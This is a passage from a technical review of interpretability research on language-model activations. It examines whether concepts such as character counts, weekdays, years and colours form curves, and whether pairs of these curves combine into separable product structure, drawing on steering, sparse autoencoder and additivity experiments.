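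We also have to choose which predictions the metric includes. In "the keys to the cabinet are", whether the noun "keys" is singular or plural barely affects the next word, "to", but it determines whether "is" or "are" comes four words later. Attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, can carry this information from an earlier layer at "keys" to the later position. A metric based only on the next word would give this factor almost no length. We could add the metrics for later predictions, but then we would have to choose how far ahead to look and which continuations to average over. We could instead choose a metric on the earlier layer directly, but we would have to justify that choice separately.

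## Testing language-model activations for product structure

Researchers have found curves in the earlier layers of several language models, mostly by applying principal component analysis, which relies on straight-line distances, to activations. Such a curve shows that the activations vary in an orderly way with one factor, such as the day of the week. To factor the representation, we also need to know whether the curves for two factors combine into a product, and few studies have tested this.

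### Curves for counts, dates and places

When a text has a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only tokens, not the layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components contained 95% of their variance.

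A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't mean the counts lie on a straight line. On the parabola (t, t²), for example, the first coordinate gives t exactly. The averages are also less noisy than individual activations. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the count from single activations, the root-mean-square error was 5 characters.

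They argue that a straight line would work poorly for this task. The gap between 41 and 42 characters has to be larger than the noise, so a line with 150 equally spaced counts would be very long. A curve that bends through six dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without making any of the vectors much longer than the others.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The days of the week are a one-dimensional factor that needs two coordinates, like the columns of the wrapped grid.

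*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) presents a method for finding the shape that a known quantity traces in a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe might be trained to predict a song's release year from its activation. Modell's method also searches for smooth functions of the year that a linear map can predict well, such as one that is high only in the 1970s. It then estimates the direction in which the activations encode each function. Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. At layer 16, the functions of the year roughly separated the decades, and many of the functions of location picked out single states. The predictions were far from exact, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on new titles for the five decade-like functions.

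In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1-8B. They wrote sentence templates and changed only the age, temperature, day or colour, which keeps most other differences out of the activations.

### Why weekdays might form a circle

Bhalla and colleagues build on *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, in which Karkada and colleagues (2026) relate these shapes to symmetries in the statistics of text. As a simplified example, suppose the similarity between two weekdays in a body of text depends only on how far apart they are: 1 for the same day, 0.5 for neighbouring days and 0 otherwise. Moving every day forward by one leaves the 7 × 7 table of similarities unchanged.

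The principal components of such a table are sine and cosine waves over the days of the week. After we subtract the average, the strongest pair is cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7), where d is the number of the day. These two coordinates place the days on a circle. Their eigenvalue is 1.62, compared with 0.78 and 0.10 for the higher-frequency pairs. A model that compresses these similarities into two dimensions would therefore produce a circle without being given the fact that weeks repeat.

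Adding dimensions also adds faster waves. Gurnee and colleagues start with points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and keep the five leading dimensions of their similarity table. Points at a moderate distance now have negative similarity, and points further away have positive similarity again. The vectors for character counts show the same ripples. *The origins of representation manifolds in large language models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots related curves for colours, dates and years. The bends in a curve may therefore reflect how many dimensions the model uses for the factor. They don't make the factor curved in the Riemannian sense, since every curve is intrinsically flat.

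### Steering along a curve

A curve could be a by-product the model never uses, so several studies changed the activations and observed the output. In a prompt where the current line had 42 characters and the next word didn't fit, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average for another. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part of the activation. Removing that part at one early layer had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a line break. This is good evidence that the character count is separate from most of what the model needs for other predictions.

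*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations to add days and months. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations smoothly from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the related words also changed smoothly.

Modell steered Llama 2-7b towards a chosen release year by adding 100 times that year's estimated vector to the activation. The intervention worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and its effect fell sharply after layer 15. The model was about as likely as before to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. If an activation is the sum of a vector for the year and a vector for everything else, moving along the curve means replacing the year vector, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the count.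 Modell instead kept the old year vector and added a much larger one, so the intervention didn't follow the curve. The experiment also measured only the year, so it doesn't show whether the model's other information about the work stayed the same.

None of these experiments establishes product structure, because each changes only one factor. Even if two factors each have a usable curve, the effect of changing one could depend on the value of the other.

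### Why dictionary features aren't factors

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues show why these vectors are an unreliable list of factors when concepts form curves, even though people often interpret each vector as one concept.

Ideally, a small fixed set of dictionary vectors would span the subspace containing the curve. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised decoder can find such a set if the set exists, the reconstruction is accurate, and the dictionary vectors differ enough from one another. For a curve that occupies six dimensions, the last condition requires every pair of dictionary vectors to have a cosine below 1/11. Alternatively, different vectors can each cover a short stretch of the curve.

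Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B and analysed those that explained over 85% of the variance. Reconstructing a curve took many more dictionary vectors than the curve had dimensions. The vectors covered overlapping stretches of the curve, and some were redundant. Among the vectors for calendar years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, much as the six hues split into remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3. Counting the vectors would therefore greatly overestimate the number of factors.

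Reassembling the curves requires grouping the vectors. Grouping them by direction didn't work well, because vectors that span the same subspace can be perpendicular. Grouping worked better when it was based on how often the vectors were active together, or on a statistical model of which ones activate or suppress one another. But Bhalla and colleagues compared these methods on only nine vectors, three each for colours, days and temperatures. They describe this kind of grouping as a workaround until someone designs autoencoders that treat curves and surfaces as basic units.

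### Two curves in one activation

Both Modell and Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. For two concepts with values a and b, and everything else fixed, this gives

x(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

A small change in both values moves the activation by u′(a)da + v′(b)db, and the squared length of this step is

‖u′(a)‖²da² + 2u′(a)·v′(b) da db + ‖v′(b)‖²db²

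The first and last terms each depend on one concept, as a product metric requires. The middle term, a cross-term, vanishes for all a and b only if every direction in which u moves is perpendicular to every direction in which v moves. This holds if the two curves lie in orthogonal subspaces but generally fails if the subspaces overlap.

For example, take two circles in three dimensions that share the second axis:

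u(a) = (cos a, sin a, 0) and v(b) = (0, cos b, sin b)

The cross-term is −2 cos a sin b da db. It vanishes at a = 90° and b = 0°. At a = 0° and b = 90°, the squared length becomes (da − db)², so a small step that raises a and b by the same amount has length zero.

Overlap also creates curvature. Each circle is flat on its own, but the surface of their sums has curvature 1 at a = 90°, b = 0°, like a unit sphere. A method based on holonomy would therefore treat the two features as one factor. Removing the overlap doesn't solve the problem, because single-parameter features are flat and holonomy can't separate several flat factors:

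| Two features added together | Squared length of a small step | What holonomy can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Circles in orthogonal planes | da² + db² | One flat block, with no preferred axes |
| Straight lines whose directions have cosine c | da² + 2c da db + db² | One flat block, with no preferred axes |
| Circles in planes that share an axis | da² − 2 cos a sin b da db + db² | One curved factor |

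A suitable inner product removes the cross-term in the second row, as it does for any two subspaces that share no direction. No inner product can do this for all concepts at once if the dimensions of their subspaces add up to more than the dimension of the activation space. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as this condition. A 4,096-dimensional activation space can contain at most 682 mutually orthogonal six-dimensional subspaces.

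The cross-term may be small in practice. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so two unrelated features would nearly form a product. But a model may align features to compare them. Claude 3.5 Haiku detects the end of a line by comparing the character count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that the probe vectors for these two quantities had cosines of at most about 0.25 in the activations. After one attention head's matrices transformed the vectors, the cosines came close to 1 for counts slightly below the line width. So whether the two quantities look separate depends on where in the computation we measure the angle.

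### Measuring the combinations

We can test the additive model without choosing an inner product. For any two values of each concept, it predicts that

x(a, b) − x(a′, b) − x(a, b′) + x(a′, b′) = 0

This is the parallelogram that Pfau and colleagues used for analogies. An invertible linear change of the activations doesn't affect the test, but the test requires measuring all four combinations and allowing for noise in the averages.

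Gurnee and colleagues came close to this test. They averaged activations late in the model for each number of characters remaining on the line, and separately for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. They then added the averages in every combination, and a plane separated the sums where the token fits from those where it doesn't. On real activations, this plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. But adding the averages assumes that the two quantities contribute additively to the activations. Testing this would require averaging the activations for each pair of values and comparing the results with the sums.

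Bhalla and colleagues find that colours form a joint surface, which they describe as a paraboloid, with a circular dimension for hue and another for lightness. If hue runs around the paraboloid and lightness along it, the same change in hue covers a longer distance where the paraboloid is wider. The surface is also curved, so it can't split into hue and lightness under straight-line distances, even though each is easy to see in the plot.

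### The surface for mean and spread

Sarfati and colleagues provide the most direct test of additivity in a pretrained language model. Besides the curve for the mean μ in Llama-3.2-1B, with the standard deviation σ fixed at 100, they found one for σ, with the mean fixed at 500. They describe the curves as orthogonal. If c(μ, σ) is the average activation for a combination, the additive model predicts that

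c(μ, σ) = c(μ, 100) + c(500, σ) − c(500, 100)

Sarfati and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of averages, added the curves in this way, and plotted the predictions next to averages measured from new combinations. The predictions clearly missed the measured surface, so two curves can be orthogonal where they cross without forming a product elsewhere.

The design has some weaknesses. The comparison is a plot with no error figure or estimate of sampling noise. Every prediction depends on the same two curves, so an error in the average at (500, 100) affects all the predictions. Fitting the best additive model to the whole grid would avoid this. The inputs are also not perfectly normal, because Sarfati and colleagues clamped them to the range from 0 to 999. With a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 200, about 7% of the numbers would be set to 999, which creates an interaction between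 mean and spread in the data itself.

A more basic problem is that an ideal model would also fail this test at the last activation. If the predictions are exactly normal, the log-ratio of the probabilities of two numbers s and t is

(s − t)μ/σ² − (s² − t²)/(2σ²)

These log-ratios are linear in the last activation, so the part of the activation that determines them is linear in μ/σ² and 1/σ², not in μ and σ. For μ = 700 and σ = 50, the additive rule gives the right value of 1/σ², but for μ/σ² it gives

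700/100² + 500/50² − 500/100² = 0.22

instead of 0.28. The resulting distribution has a mean of 550 instead of 700. The same activations would pass the test if we used μ/σ² and 1/σ² as the two factors. This argument doesn't cover earlier layers or the model's final normalisation, but it shows that the failure may come from the choice of coordinates.

The result does count against a linear disentangled representation of mean and standard deviation, because its separate parts would make it additive. It doesn't rule out a product metric. Consider a flat sheet rolled into a cylinder along its diagonal:

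x(a, b) = (cos((a + b)/√2), sin((a + b)/√2), (a − b)/√2)

The squared length of a small step is da² + db², so this is a product metric, but x isn't a sum of a function of a and a function of b.

If we measure distances by the predictions, however, mean and spread can't form a product at all. The Fisher metric for normal distributions is

(dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ²

The metric has no cross-term, but the length of a step in the mean depends on the spread, since a shift of 10 is easier to notice when σ is 20 than when it is 200. The metric also has constant negative curvature, so no change of coordinates would make it a product. Mean and spread are easy to control in an experiment, but they are a poor choice for testing whether language models factor their activations.

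### Small transformers trained on known factors

The clearest evidence of separate parts comes from transformers trained on artificial data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden random processes in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each output one of three symbols, and the other two each output one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations became a single token. The transformer received only the token numbers, with no indication that each token combined five symbols.

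To predict the next token, the model has to track the probabilities of the hidden states. Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional state. A joint representation, the tensor product of the five states, would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. But if each token lets the model update the probabilities for each process separately, the model can store five distributions with two dimensions each, 10 in total, without losing any information.

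After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations. The predicted number was 10 if the model represented the beliefs separately and 135 if it represented them jointly. The main model had only 120 dimensions and so couldn't have held the full joint representation, but Shai and colleagues obtained similar results with 480.

They also checked the angles between the subspaces by varying one process at a time while holding the symbols of the others fixed. The five processes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so their subspaces were close to orthogonal. Even the vectors for single tokens had this structure, with about 12 directions, two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

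The parts remained separate when some processes influenced others, as long as the model could still update its beliefs about each process separately after each token. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Each token then carries information about either all the processes or none of them, so the model's beliefs about them become correlated. With 20% random tokens, the activations stayed close to the dimension of the separate beliefs, although this made the predictions worse. With more noise, the activations first dropped to about 10 dimensions and later expanded. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a preference for factoring, but it could also mean that models learn the strongest patterns first, whether or not those patterns correspond to factors.

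This is a product in the statistical sense, since its parts are beliefs that one can update independently, each about a different process. Measuring holonomy couldn't have revealed it, because each belief varies within a flat plane. The activations may not form a smooth surface, since the individual processes are known to produce fractal patterns. Shai and colleagues identified the parts by controlling the processes, which isn't possible with ordinary text. They leave finding such subspaces without supervision to future tools.

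### Finding a group that acts on text

The symmetry-based definition requires a group whose transformations apply to every state. We can rotate any image of the rabbit, but "one day later" has no clear effect on a sentence that doesn't mention a day. No known group acts on text in general in a way that matches the factors people care about.

Templates can avoid this problem. In the sentence "We met on a Wednesday in March", we can shift the day through a cycle of seven and the month through a cycle of twelve. The two shifts commute, and the direct product of the cyclic groups they generate acts on a set of 84 sentences. One could then record transitions and fit a matrix to each shift, as Dang-Nhu and colleagues did with images.

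A good fit on those sentences would mean little, though, because if the 84 activations are linearly independent, which is likely in 4,096 dimensions, some matrix produces any rearrangement of them. A meaningful test would fit the matrix for "one day later" on eleven of the months and apply it to the twelfth, or to a different template. Success would support a claim only about dates in sentences of this kind.

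Many edits also can't be undone. Deleting an adjective loses information, and so does replacing both "sofa" and "couch" with "sofa". Other edits can go out of range. Llama-3.2-1B has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so adding 1 to 999 leaves the range that Sarfati and colleagues studied. One can restrict the test to reversible substitutions, treat a range of numbers as a piece of a line rather than a full group, or use the more general algebras of Dean and colleagues.

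Even a simple edit to a prompt may change several factors. Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in a prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, keeping the standard deviation the same. The spread of the model's predictions still rose, and took about 300 tokens to return to its earlier value. To change only the mean, one has to compare separate prompts after the model's predictions have settled, instead of switching the mean partway through a single prompt.

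### Correlated concepts

The curves above come from averages, which can mix concepts that occur together. If an activation is u(a) + v(b), the average over all texts with a given a is

u(a) + E[v(b) | a]

where the second term is the average of v(b) over those texts. If a and b are independent, this term is constant and the averages trace u. Otherwise, the curve for a also contains part of v. Suppose that films made up 20% of the works from 1950 and 60% of those from 2010. The average for the year would then move by 0.4 times the difference between the vectors for films and other works, even if year and medium were perfectly additive. Modell's method explicitly assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text.

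Balancing the dataset, for instance with equal numbers of films, songs and books for every year, removes known correlations. Templates also fix the rest of the sentence. Another option, used by Shai and colleagues, is to hold the other factors fixed, subtract the average for each combination of them, and then pool the results. But some combinations rarely occur in real text, and the model may behave atypically on artificial examples of them.

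### Discrete tokens and varying dimension

The vocabulary has nothing between Wednesday and Thursday, so averaging the activations for each weekday gives only seven points. Many smooth curves pass through those points, so the averages alone don't determine a manifold's tangent vectors. This matters for the general claim that activations lie on a manifold. Mabrok reports that Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors that models assign to tokens before adding context, and found that manifolds don't describe them well. Mabrok replies that from layer 1 onwards, the model's nonlinear processing organises the activations onto a low-dimensional manifold, and cites estimates of their dimension as confirmation.

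The evidence for this reply is weaker than it seems, because points can have a low estimated dimension without forming a manifold. Mabrok's hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it requires each layer's activations to lie in a smooth low-dimensional manifold, and a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. A useful test therefore has to predict something about new points. With numbers, one can fit a curve to some values and check whether it predicts others. Sarfati and colleagues did this for linear classifiers that recognise the mean, and could approximate the classifier for 350 from those for 300 and 400. A mean can also take values between those of the tokens, so it is better than weekdays for studying small steps.

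The number of dimensions may also vary between regions of the representation space, but GEOMANCER needs a single dimension for the whole dataset. For example, the number of characters left on a line matters only in wrapped text. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that different regions of a language model's representation space can have different densities and dimensions. To choose training problems for a model, they repeatedly divide its activations into clusters, stopping when a cluster's estimated dimension is low and its neighbour graph is connected.

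A researcher could use the same checks to select regions in which to look for factors. A region that passes them isn't necessarily a manifold. For example, three line segments joined in a Y are connected and one-dimensional, but they don't form a manifold where they meet. The researcher could catch some of these cases by estimating the dimension separately around each point and discarding points where the estimate changes with the size of the neighbourhood.
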